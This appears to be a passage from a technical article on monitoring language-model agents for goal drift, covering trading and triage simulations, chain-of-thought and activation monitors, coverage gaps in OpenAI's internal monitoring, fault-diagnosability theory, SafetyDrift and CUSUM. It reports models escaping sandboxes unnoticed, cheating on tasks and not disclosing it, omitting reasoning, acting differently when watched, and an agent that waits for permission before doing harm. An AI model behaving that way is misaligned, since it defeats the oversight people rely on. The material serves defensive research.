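| Left 40 uninvested | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0.2 |
| Invested new money correctly but kept 50 in old, wrong stocks | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.5 |
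| Switched to the other goal completely | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1 |

The score measures only the current portfolio, so an agent that starts with the wrong stocks can score 0.5 without making a wrong trade, and an agent that corrects itself returns to 0. Arike and colleagues used a cumulative score, so an early lapse still counts after the agent corrects itself.

Under 30 steps of pressure, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, showed zero or almost zero drift. But when newer models took over runs in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the drift worse over the next 10 steps. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the assigned goal.

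In a harder version, the agent had instructions to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then return to maximising profit. GPT-4o-mini ran those 32 steps and 10 more before a newer model took over. Most of the newer models identified profit as the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently brought the score back to 0 within 10 steps.

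A monitor that learns what is normal from an agent's early behaviour, as the one in Fernandez's simulation did, can miss inherited drift. If the agent takes over a run that has already drifted, the monitor will learn the drifted behaviour as its baseline and find no change afterwards. It would need the original instructions, or the record from before the handover, to detect the drift.

It is also hard to predict which agents need watching. Menon and colleagues gave models a system prompt with one goal and a user message with the opposite one. Qwen3-235B ranked third at obeying the system prompt, yet it was one of the models that readily inherited drift. Some apparent drift came from the instructions. GPT-5-mini consistently kept to its goal when the prompt mentioned that the budget included stocks it already held, but struggled to when the prompt left this out.

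The researchers repeated part of the work in a simulated emergency room. The agent's instructions were to put insured patients first, while patient deaths and messages from administrators pushed it to put the sickest first. Here the score is the share of possible misorderings that occur in the queue. A queue of five patients with 2 wrongly ordered pairs out of a possible 10 scores 0.2. Many people would approve of an agent that drifted here, but the score measures only the distance from the assigned goal. The effect of an inherited history differed greatly between the two simulations, and results in the trading one varied a lot from run to run, with only ten runs per experiment. The models date from 2025 or earlier. These experiments are good evidence of the forms drift can take, but not of how often it occurs in the agents that companies use now.

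A single number can measure drift in a portfolio, but not in a coding agent. A coding agent's monitor has to infer drift from records of the agent's actions, chain of thought, activations and effects on the environment.

### Actions

Nearly every monitor can read an agent's actions, and those actions reveal drift once the old and new goals call for different steps. How much they reveal depends on whether the monitor evaluates steps individually or together. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected runs in which an attacker had turned the agent to aims such as stealing data or deleting logs, with every step using legitimate tools. They applied nine measures to individual steps, including how unpredictable each step was and how well earlier events explained it, and computed each measure with three language models. The best of the 27 combinations scored 0.73, where guessing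 would score 0.5. Unpredictability was practically useless, scoring between 0.47 and 0.56.

The researchers then had a language model judge the same runs on whether the agent had stayed within its role, was still pursuing its assigned goal and had evidence for what it did. Scores rose to between 0.97 and 0.99. The action log had already contained signs of drift, but the monitor could detect them only by comparing the run with the task.

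Those scores came from completed runs. To judge a run in progress, He and colleagues built a monitor that turns each step into a single deviation, $u_t$, and keeps a running total:

$$s_t = \gamma\, s_{t-1} + u_t.$$

The factor γ makes older steps count for less. If γ is 0.9, one step with a deviation of 0.2 gives a total of 0.2, but ten such steps in a row give a total of 1.3. With an alarm threshold of 1, the monitor would flag the series but not the single step.

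They tested this monitor on 248 runs of desktop computer tasks, financial analysis and queries to clinical records. When either of the two larger of three language models interpreted the steps, the monitor's F1 score, which falls if it misses drifted runs or flags clean ones, was above 93% in every domain. At most about one clean run in 24 raised an alarm. However, the runs averaged only eight steps, and the researchers had introduced the drift at a chosen point. An alarm at any step counted as a success, so a high F1 score does not show that the alarm would have come before harm.

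A monitor also does much better when it is given the agent's purpose. On the same AgentDojo runs, Copty et al.'s detector scored 0.843 with no information about the agent's purpose, 0.897 with the agent's raw configuration, and the 0.949 mentioned earlier with a structured profile of its purpose and limits. He et al. left runs unchanged but gave their monitor the description of a different task. The monitor's scores rose, as they should, and separated the mismatched pairs from the genuine ones at 0.96 or better in all three domains.

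Actions reveal little when an agent drifts by leaving something undone. Capable models can also make an action log harder to judge. The pre-deployment tests behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) included a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. Models tried to escape it while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made in the least protected sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for a newer model, which the institute identifies only by the code name DERWENT.

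Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try to escape in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The institute was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The 45% depends on how often the model managed to escape as well as how often the monitor missed it, so part of the rise may reflect greater skill at escaping, with no change in how well the monitor reads actions. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated operations.

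### Chain of thought

Reasoning text can reveal drift before the agent acts on it. If the billing agent writes that the bug can wait and that it will delete old folders first, a monitor can flag this before the folders are deleted. The text can also distinguish actions that look the same in the action log, such as opening the wrong folder by mistake and opening it to rewrite the tests. It may also show a decision to do nothing, which leaves no action to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

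An agent can describe its goal correctly and still fail to pursue it. In some of the trading runs, Menon and colleagues found that agents wrote messages consistent with the assigned goal while their portfolios drifted from it. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually appeared to identify the right goal after taking over a drifted run, but had trouble acting on it. A monitor that read only their reasoning might well have missed the problem.

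The relevant reasoning can also be missing from a model's chain of thought. UK AISI tested models for cheating, which it defines as pursuing a goal through unintended or unauthorised means, and every model it tested attempted it. The models often did not reason about the cheating in their chain of thought and did not reliably report it when asked. Cheating is different from goal drift, but a monitor that looks for drift depends on the same text.

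How much a model has to write down depends partly on how hard a problem it can solve without writing. The institute's December 2026 tests measured this by having models answer mathematics problems without any written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网科技 reports, while the previous best among the tested models solved problems estimated to take about 6 minutes. Deciding to tidy a code base instead of repairing a billing module surely takes less thought than a 40-minute problem, so a model this capable could probably make such a decision without writing anything about it. The tests don't show how often that happens, because they measured what models can do when they are not allowed to write.

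The same tests examined whether models could leave specified content out of their reasoning when told to. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words of reasoning. That is fairly good news for monitoring long runs, where an agent writes a great deal. The institute limits the finding to models explicitly told to omit something and gives no figure for how common such omissions are in ordinary use.

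OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the causes of both trends. Models that had learned to predict text better in their initial training could solve more problems without written reasoning, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, and training on text written by other models could both increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects the chain of thought to become weaker evidence as models become more intelligent.

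### Internal activations

A monitor with access to a model's activations doesn't depend on what the model chooses to write. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Copty and colleagues describe a detector called TaskTracker, which looks for a change in activations after the model has read outside material, such as a web page. In simplified form, its score is

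$$\text{score} = w \cdot (a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}) + b,$$

where a stands for the activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A high score suggests that the material has pulled the model away from its task. Copty and colleagues note that the probes also worked on kinds of attack that were absent from their training.

This design suits planted instructions because the probe can compare activations from before and after the agent reads the page. Drift that builds up over 200 steps has no single moment that separates before from after. A probe could compare current activations with those from the start of the run, but they would differ for many innocent reasons, since the agent is at a different stage of the job. No probe can detect a difference that exists only in the outside world, such as an alias that points to the wrong service.

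Probes also require access to the model's activations, which a company using another firm's model over the internet normally cannot read. In practice, then, probes are available mostly to developers and to users of open-weight models. OpenAI uses activation probes as the lowest layer of its internal monitoring system, below a model that reviews the agent's work and an agent that investigates.

There is much less evidence on how well probes detect drift in working agents than on how well monitors detect it from actions or reasoning text. Srivastava assumed a probe's accuracy in the calculation rather than measuring it. More generally, UK AISI says many monitoring techniques are new and their efficacy and limits are poorly understood.

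### Effects on the environment

Effects include changed files, sent messages, account balances and anything else that instruments outside the agent can record. They are the most direct evidence of drift by inaction. In the trading runs where models invested new money properly but kept the old stocks, the reasoning and the latest trades looked right, and only the portfolio showed the problem. Effects can also distinguish two runs that differ only in the outside world.

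But an effect comes after the action that caused it. If the first visible effect is a deleted folder, the monitor has detected the harm, not the drift. Effects are most useful when harm builds up gradually or when small, reversible changes come first.

Some tasks also have hardly any effects to observe. Besides ordinary drift, He and colleagues tested 87 runs in which each step fitted the task but the run as a whole went wrong, for example because the agent left a required part undone or kept working after the task was complete. On desktop tasks, where finishing usually leaves a visible sign such as a saved file, the monitor reached an F1 score of 98.4% with GPT-4o interpreting the steps and 74.5% with a smaller model. Across all nine combinations of domain and model, the median F1 score was 18.2% and the lowest was 0.

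The low scores came mainly from the financial and clinical tasks, which consist largely of reading. An agent might check a revenue figure in a company's filings three times because it is careful, or because it has lost track of having finished. The log shows three readings of the same page in either case, and nothing in the environment shows when the question was answered.

He and colleagues conclude that changing the alarm threshold cannot supply evidence that the environment doesn't expose. A lower threshold catches more of the faulty runs but also flags more of the clean ones, as the indistinguishability argument predicts. Another monitor in their comparison caught many of the faulty runs but raised false alarms on 96.6% of the clean ones. Three others detected almost none of the faulty runs, whether they read a single step, a short window or the complete log.

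Changing the environment would help. For example, a financial research tool could log when the agent submits an answer and which page supports it. The log would then show that any later reading was unnecessary for that answer. Such a change may take less work than building a better monitor, and it would help every monitor that reads the log.

### How far to trust the measurements

Most of these figures come from tests, and Santos-Grueiro's experiment showed that a model can behave differently when it recognises one. According to 凤凰网科技, UK AISI's December report also found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored. Good behaviour in a monitored test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in unmonitored work. These changes could also distort measurements of how well monitors work, since drift in a test may not resemble drift in use.

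Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, describes a UK AISI case study in which one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23%, depending on how the researchers had prepared the test cases. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the test cases.

In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) warned that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention. By December, the institute's researchers had test results to compare with that forecast. Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

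Even so, monitors catch real misbehaviour. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Rein (2026) observes that recent incidents left significant evidence in reasoning text, logs and other records. In one, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. Rein thinks current models still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. According to 凤凰网科技, the UK institute also considers monitoring useful, although it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

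The incidents are more realistic than any test, but they are a biased sample, because an incident that left no evidence would probably go unrecorded. The known cases therefore can't show how often monitors catch misbehaviour. They do show that the evidence is often there and that a monitor can find it quickly. Rein worries that this may not last, and the post recommends that developers treat an agent's transcripts as untrusted and protect the systems that record and display them as critical security infrastructure.

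### How much of the activity monitors read

A monitor can detect drift only in the activity it reads. If it reads a share c of all agent activity and catches a share p of the drift in what it reads, then it catches

$$c \times p$$

of all drift, provided that drift is equally common in the rest. A monitor that catches 95% of drift but reads 75% of the activity catches about 71% overall, and even a perfect one would miss a quarter.

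Outsiders rarely learn c, the fraction of agent activity under monitoring. The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had an unusual opportunity to estimate it when each sent a researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, explain that this fraction was one of the exercise's main subjects. The two researchers could see the company's code, the monitor's prompts and internal documentation, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, excluding changes then in progress.

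METR estimated that 99.2% of internal traffic for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports a lower estimate for agents that reached the company's strongest models through its general API, roughly 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. These figures cover only OpenAI's internal use, not its customers' agents.

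The monitor did not read all the traffic that was eligible for monitoring. When an agent's context fills up, it condenses its memory to make room for more work, and the monitor skipped these events. Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, reports METR's estimate that this gap left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unread from May to July. If so, the monitor read about 89% of all internal Codex traffic in that period, rather than the 99.2% that was eligible. OpenAI's staff had found the problem before the exercise began and fixed it during the exercise.

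The formula may overstate the monitor's performance in a case like this, because the unread traffic was not a random sample. An agent can lose part of its instructions when it condenses its memory, so drift may well be more common around those events than elsewhere. The monitor also did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began. Models in training may behave differently from finished ones, so coverage of finished models provides little evidence about them.

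A monitor with complete coverage can still detect drift late. Constantin reports that during the same period, the monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to its user. If an agent works for three hours before handing back control and drifts after ten minutes, D is at least 2 hours 50 minutes, even though the monitor eventually reads every step.

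## Detecting drift before the point of no return

A monitor that reads a three-hour run only after it ends may still detect the drift every time. Diagnosability allows this because it limits the detection delay regardless of when the harm occurs. Suppose a drifted billing agent always deletes a folder and then writes a summary that lists the deletion. The monitor can detect the drift from the summary in every run, but only after the folder is gone.

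An alarm must also leave enough time, R, for the response. Once less than R remains before the harm, the run has passed the point of no return, because the harm will occur even if the monitor raises an alarm.

### Immediate, bounded and eventual detection

The definitions in Bollig's lecture notes allow three different guarantees about an error that the observer cannot see directly:

- **Immediate:** the observer knows about the error at the step where it occurs.
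- **Bounded:** the observer knows within D steps, where D is a single number that holds for every run.
- **Eventual:** the observer always finds out, but the wait has no limit.

In symbols, with e for the error,

$$\text{bounded: } \mathsf{G}(e \to \mathsf{X}^D\,\mathsf{K}\,\mathsf{P}\,e), \qquad \text{eventual: } \mathsf{G}(e \to \mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{K}\,\mathsf{P}\,e).$$

G means "at every step", Xᴰ means "D steps later", F means "at some later step", K means "the observer knows", and P means "at some time in the past". The immediate guarantee is the bounded guarantee with D = 0.

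The slow system described earlier, in which r always follows an error but can take any number of steps to appear, has only the eventual guarantee. Bollig also describes a system with the immediate guarantee. Its signal is blank at the step where the error occurs and p at every other step. The observer has to remember the blank, because all the later signals look normal.

In an ordinary system with finitely many states, Bollig notes, eventual detection always implies a bound on the delay. Such a system has only finitely many pairs of states, so a faulty run and a healthy one that looked alike for long enough would enter the kind of loop described earlier, and the error might never be detected. The slow system is an exception only because its definition rules out an endless run of p after an error. A developer who expects drift to "show up sooner or later" may be making the same kind of assumption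 about an agent.

When a bound exists, engineers can calculate the smallest one. *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (Cassez, 2010) covers this calculation for systems that run on a clock and systems that only count events. In one timed example, event b follows event a within 3 time units in a healthy run and after more than 3 in a faulty one. The events are the same in both runs, so a monitor could not detect the fault from a log without timestamps.

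A bound on the time to evidence that is shorter than the shortest time to harm would be enough for detection before harm, but it isn't necessary. Suppose one kind of drift produces evidence after 2 steps and harm at step 5, while another produces evidence after 8 steps and harm at step 20. The bound is 8 steps and the earliest harm comes at step 5, yet the evidence comes before the harm in both cases. We therefore have to compare the time to evidence with the time to harm within each run.

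### Safe diagnosability

Andrea Paoli and Stéphane Lafortune made this comparison part of the definition in *Safe diagnosability for fault-tolerant supervision of discrete-event systems* (2005). Paoli, Sartini and Lafortune (2008), in *A fault tolerant architecture for supervisory control of discrete event systems*, restate it. The designer lists sequences of events that must not occur after a fault. Let s be a run that ends in a fault, t a continuation of it, and $t_c$ the shortest part of t after which the monitor can be certain of the fault. The system is safely diagnosable if it is diagnosable and, for every such s and t,

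$$s\,t_c \text{ contains no forbidden sequence.}$$

A monitor fails to detect drift in time if it is still uncertain after the forbidden sequence has happened, or if it becomes certain only at the event that completes the sequence.

*Decentralized Diagnosis of Event-Driven Systems for Safely Reacting to Failures* (Qiu and Kumar, 2005) gives a simpler test for safe diagnosability, which examines only runs that are still safe but could become unsafe with one more event. A diagnosable system is safely diagnosable exactly when, in all of these runs, the monitor has already established that the fault occurred. This test takes polynomial time in the size of the system, whereas the original could take exponential time.

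In their example, moving the harm by one step changes whether a monitor can detect drift before harm occurs. The version here uses a payments agent and a single monitor. Let a mean that the agent enters a payment and b that it updates the ledger. A clean run is a, b, b, b and so on. A drifted run starts with an unseen change of goal and continues a, a, b, b, where nobody asked for the second payment. Under batch release, the bank sends payments at the next ledger update. Under instant release, it sends each payment as soon as the agent enters it.

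| Visible event | Clean run | Drifted run | What the monitor knows in the drifted run | Batch release | Instant release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a | Nothing yet | No harm | No harm |
| 2 | b | a | Drift has occurred | No harm yet | Unwanted payment leaves |
| 3 | b | b | Drift has occurred | Unwanted payment leaves | Money already gone |

The agent, the monitor and the detection delay are the same in both versions. Under batch release, the monitor can identify the drift with certainty one step before the harm, so the system is safely diagnosable. Under instant release, the drifted run first differs from a clean run at the harmful act. One step earlier, the monitor has seen only one `a`, and every clean run also begins that way, so it cannot detect the drift in time.

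If the payment is instant, better analysis of these events would not let the monitor detect the drift before harm occurs. The bank could delay the payment, or the monitor could read something that shows the drift earlier, such as reasoning text in which the agent plans the second payment before entering it.

Timely detection therefore depends on whether drifted and clean runs start to differ early enough before harm. As long as an agent whose goal has changed still acts exactly as a clean agent would, its actions do no harm, and neither does failing to detect the change. Leaving out a step counts as acting differently, so drift by inaction can still do harm. This reasoning also doesn't cover cases like the network alias, where the same command has different effects because the outside world has changed.

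Detecting drift with certainty one step before harm may still be too late for a response. Paoli and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, safe controllability, under which an event that the controller can prevent must come between the detection and the forbidden sequence. The batch version fails this test if the ledger update counts as the forbidden event, because the update immediately follows the detection. An operator would have to stop the agent within a single step.

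### Predicting harm

In some systems, a monitor can predict a fault before it happens. Genc and Lafortune (2009) study this property in *Predictability of event occurrences in partially-observed discrete-event systems*. A fault is predictable if there is always a point before it happens when every run consistent with the monitor's observations will reach the fault within a bounded number of events. Predictability is stronger than diagnosability, which allows the monitor to detect the fault after it happens.

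Cassez and Grastien (2013), in *Predictability of Event Occurrences in Timed Systems*, add a minimum warning time, k. In their example, a healthy run shows a and then b, while a faulty run shows a, then c, then the fault. A monitor that reads only the order of events cannot predict the fault until c occurs, and the fault is the next event. A monitor with a clock can predict the fault earlier, because b always arrives within two time units in a healthy run. If b has not appeared by then, the fault is coming and is still at least three time units away.

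This definition fits the warning margin well if designers treat the harm, rather than the drift, as the event to predict. Then k is the guaranteed time between alarm and harm, and the alarm is timely whenever k is greater than R. Bollig lists several possible meanings of bounded prediction, including knowing exactly when an error will come, that it will come within D steps, or only that it will come at some point. An operator who intends to stop the agent needs only the last of these, provided it comes early enough.

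In the air heater studied by Wang and colleagues, predicting a fault can be more useful than diagnosing it. By the time a high temperature confirms that the fan is clogged, overheating may already be doing permanent damage. In their model, abnormal dust always leads to a clog, so a dust report gives warning before the fan fails. Engineers can also combine prediction and diagnosis, as *Combining Online Diagnosis and Prognosis for Safe Controllability* does.

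An agent's drift rarely makes harm inevitable in this strict sense, because the agent may run out of time, lose access or finish its task before it does anything harmful. A useful forecast therefore has to be a probability, and the theory has moved some way in that direction. *Safe Diagnosability of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* (Liu and Qiu, 2008) extends safe diagnosability to systems with random behaviour. The forecast may also have to cover steps that are harmless individually but harmful together. *Predictability of Sequence Patterns in Discrete Event Systems* (Jéron, Marchand and colleagues) studies how to predict a whole pattern of events before the system completes it.

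### SafetyDrift

In *SafetyDrift*, Aditya Dhodapkar and Farhaan Pishori apply both ideas to language-model agents. They use "safety drift" to mean a series of steps that each look safe but together break a safety rule. For example, an agent asked to share a summary of customer feedback reads customer records, saves them to a working file, and emails the team a message that includes the raw data. This can happen without a change in the agent's goal, so the experiment tests early warning of harm rather than detection of goal drift.

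Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. These give 60 possible combinations, which 12 rules sort into five risk levels. In the example, reading the records takes the agent from safe to mild, saving them leaves it at mild, and sending the email takes it to violated. A run that reaches violated stays there, because sending the email can't be undone.

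The model is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next level depends only on the current level. The researchers estimated these probabilities from 2,375 steps in 285 runs.

| Current level | Safe next | Mild next | Elevated next | Critical next | Violated next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
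| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If P is this table written as a matrix, the probability of a violation within h steps from level i is

$$[P^h]_{i,\text{violated}}.$$

From the critical state, the chance of avoiding a violation for five steps is 0.93⁵, or about 0.70, so the chance of a violation is about 30%. The chance is higher from the mild state, at 46%, because the table combines different kinds of task and mild states occur mostly in communication tasks, where violations are common. Within each kind of task, a higher level means a higher risk.

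The model also implies that every agent will violate the rules if it runs forever, because an agent at each level has some chance of moving up and no chance of moving down. This result follows from the model's assumptions and is of little use for predicting how real agents behave, since they stop when they finish their tasks. The runs in the study lasted between 2 and 25 steps.

Dhodapkar and Pishori define a point of no return as a level from which the probability of a violation within five steps is above 85%. They found such points only in communication tasks, where the probability was 85.1% from the mild level and 96.9% from the elevated level. It was between 56% and 67% from every level in data-handling tasks, and below 5% in system administration and debugging. The term is a little misleading because these forecasts are for an agent that nobody stops, so a level above 85% may be a good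 place to intervene. It is strictly a point of no return only if the response would take longer than the remaining steps.

The full data set had 357 runs of 40 simulated tasks, all with Claude Sonnet. The researchers tested their monitor on 72 runs held out from training and compared it with a keyword filter and a smaller model, Claude Haiku, used as a judge.

| Monitor | Violating runs caught | Clean runs flagged |
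|---|---|---|
| Markov model for each kind of task | 36 of 38 (94.7%) | 4 of 34 (11.8%) |
| Keyword filter | 17 of 38 (44.7%) | 19 of 34 (55.9%) |
| Judge that sees one step | 20 of 38 (52.6%) | 13 of 34 (38.2%) |
| Judge that also sees the three latest actions | 22 of 38 (57.9%) | 16 of 34 (47.1%) |

On average, the Markov monitor raised its alarm 3.7 steps before the violation, and most warnings came 2 to 7 steps ahead. Each check took less than 0.01 milliseconds, compared with about 600 milliseconds for the judges.

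### What so small a test supports

The detection figures are less impressive given how strongly violations depended on the type of task. In the full data set, all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the other 157. The researchers kept these proportions when they divided the runs, so the test set should contain about 20 communication runs, all violating, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 of them violating. Someone who flagged every run of these two types without reading any actions would match the monitor's score exactly, catching 36 of the 38 violating runs and wrongly flagging 4 of the 34 clean ones.

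Other results in the paper fit this explanation. The monitor worked best with an alarm threshold between 0.4 and 0.5, and the forecast for data-handling runs never fell below 0.56, so a threshold in that range would flag all of them. A model that also used the previous level predicted the next one more accurately (81.6% versus 75.3%), but its detection and false alarm rates were identical to the simpler model's. The test therefore gives no evidence that the monitor can predict which data-handling runs will go wrong. The comparison with the judges is also uneven, because the judges had to assess whether the current action was a violation, rather than predict a later one.

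Another weakness is that the labels come from a classifier that recorded which tool the agent used but not what it sent. An agent that removed all the customer data before emailing its summary could still count as having leaked it. The researchers acknowledge that this probably inflates the violation rate in communication tasks. The monitor relies on the same classifier.

The published 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 83% to 99%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the data include 5 to 10 runs of each task, and runs of the same task are likely to resemble each other. Another 19 runs with Claude Haiku produced similar violation rates, but 19 runs are too few to show that the pattern holds across models.

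The experiment does support the more modest conclusion that, in these tasks, the combination of access that made a leak possible usually appeared several steps before the leak, and a program that uses very little compute could recognise it. Whether the average warning of 3.7 steps is enough depends on R. If an agent takes 10 seconds per step, the average warning is 37 seconds and a two-step warning is 20 seconds. An automatic stop might act in that time, but a person who needs 10 minutes could not.

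### Early warning in robots and coding agents

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, report something that most evaluations of monitors leave out, which is how much of the detection comes early. They trained a linear probe to read a robot's progress from the activations of the model that controls it. The probe estimates how much of the task remains, and the monitor compares this with the amount that usually remains at that time:

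$$s_t = \hat{\zeta}_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right).$$

Here $\hat{\zeta}_t$ is the probe's estimate of the fraction of the task remaining at step $t$, and $\mu_T$ is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs take 100 steps on average, 40% of the task should remain at step 60. An estimate of 70% gives a score of 0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds its threshold.

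The researchers tested the monitor on 600 simulated runs, half of which failed. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the monitor had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through the run, 19% at the halfway point, 54% at three quarters and 64% by the end. Someone who saw only the final figure would badly overestimate how many failures an operator could still prevent at the halfway point. A competing monitor, trained on both failed and successful runs, did better early on, catching 37% of failures by the halfway point.

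These times are measured from the start of the run, not from when the failure began, so they don't measure D. Task failure also differs from goal drift. A robot that drops a block is still trying to stack it and falls behind schedule, whereas a drifted agent may not fall behind. Even at detecting task failures, the probe did poorly when a robot poured coffee beans, scoring 0.26 where random guessing would score 0.5. The researchers suggest that spills can happen by chance and look too small to affect the activations much.

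A monitor that checks too rarely can also fail to act on an early sign in time. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent whose adviser, a second language model, reviewed its work every five steps. At step 10 the agent was looking at the bug, but the adviser wrongly concluded that the agent had not found it and told it to keep exploring. The adviser suggested a fix after step 15, when the agent had already decided to give up.

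Their alternative, LivePlan, checks every step against fixed rules before the agent carries it out and consults the adviser only when a step breaks one. On one set of programming problems, the agent based on DeepSeek-V3 solved 21.8% by itself, 28.8% with advice every five steps and 34.1% with LivePlan. Timing may explain part of the gain from 28.8% to 34.1%, but LivePlan also differs in how it detects problems. The researchers use "drift" to mean leaving the expected plan, for example by submitting a patch without testing it or repeating an action to no purpose. An agent could do either while still pursuing its assigned goal.

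### Gradual and abrupt drift

Abrupt drift is easier to recognise, as the earlier detection figures showed, but it can leave less time to act. Whether a monitor detects gradual drift in time depends on how much harm the operator is willing to accept.

Suppose a purchasing agent spends $100 at each step. If its drift is gradual, it diverts $1 to the wrong purpose at the first step after drift begins, $2 at the second, and so on, for a total of n(n + 1)/2 dollars after n steps. If its drift is abrupt, it diverts the full $100 every time. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as a single step diverts at least $20, so it detects the gradual drift at step 20, after a loss of $210, and the abrupt drift at step 1, after a loss of $100.

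| Loss that counts as harm | Kind of drift | Alarm at step | Harm at step | Steps left to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | Gradual | 20 | 32 | 12 |
| $500 | Abrupt | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| $200 | Gradual | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| $200 | Abrupt | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Gradual drift leaves three times as many steps to respond with a limit of $500, but none with a limit of $200. If the operator counts any lost dollar as harm, both kinds of drift do harm at the first step and the monitor cannot prevent either. The operator therefore has to set a limit before calculating H for gradual harm.

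Gradual drift also has no obvious point at which to raise the alarm. In SafetyDrift's communication tasks, the forecast was above 85% from the mild level onwards, so the first move to mild was a natural trigger. In data handling, where SafetyDrift describes the drift as gradual, the forecast was much the same at every level, so any alarm level would have been somewhat arbitrary.

A gradual change of goal can still end in sudden harm. The billing agent might give tidying slightly more priority at each step, then delete the customer records with one command. Gradual drift gives the monitor more time only if the earlier steps leave evidence that it can read.

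### An agent that waits for an opportunity

An agent's goal can also change long before it has a chance to act on the new one. Suppose that at step 10 the billing agent acquires the goal of deleting old folders, but it has no permission to delete anything until step 500. For 490 steps, the new goal may call for the same actions as the old one. When the agent receives permission, it immediately deletes the folders. The time to harm is long, but a monitor that reads only actions gives no more warning than it would under instant release.

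The agent may have had no occasion to behave differently, or it may be waiting deliberately. Its action log would look the same either way. Its reasoning text or activations might reveal the goal during those 490 steps, as might a planted test of the kind described earlier, such as giving it permission to delete a dummy folder.

Predicting the harm from the agent's behaviour is no easier, because the harm depends on whether someone grants the permission. But operators often know which permissions and tools make serious harm possible, even when they cannot tell what goal an agent is pursuing. Qiu and Kumar's condition also draws attention to those permissions and tools, since it concerns only the runs that are one event away from harm. The billing agent reaches that point when it can delete the only copy of something.

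SafetyDrift's monitor roughly works by tracking what data and tools the agent has used, so it could raise an alarm about an agent that had given no sign of a new goal. But it treats an agent that hasn't drifted the same way if it has had the same access. In the communication tasks, that would mean an alarm for nearly every agent that reads customer records as part of its job.

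## How long detection takes: delay against false alarms

A second payment that nobody asked for can reveal drift in a single step, but most evidence is weaker. Suppose the billing agent opens a file outside its module in 2% of its steps while it is repairing the module, and in 10% once its goal has changed to tidying the whole code base. A monitor that raised an alarm at the first outside file would give a false alarm about every 50 steps. If it waited for 20 outside files, it would take about 200 steps to detect the drift and would still give a false alarm about every 1,000 steps.

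Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with the trade-off between detection delay and false alarms. It gives a rule for raising the alarm and a formula for the shortest average delay any rule can achieve at a given false alarm rate.

### Page's CUSUM rule

The standard rule is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. The monitor keeps a running total S, which starts at zero, and updates it at every step:

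$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\right).$$

Here $x_t$ is what the monitor observes at step t, $p_1$ is the probability of that observation if the agent has drifted, and $p_0$ is its probability if the agent has not. For the billing agent, the rule works as follows:

1. If the agent opens an outside file, add ln(0.10/0.02), which is 1.609.
2. If it does not, add ln(0.90/0.98), which is −0.085.
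3. If the total has fallen below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h.

| Steps | Outside file? | Change | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | −0.085 | 0 (reset) |
| 2 | Yes | +1.609 | 1.61 |
| 3 to 12 | No | −0.85 | 0.76 |
| 13 | Yes | +1.609 | 2.37 |
| 14 to 20 | No | −0.60 | 1.77 |
| 21 | Yes | +1.609 | 3.38 |

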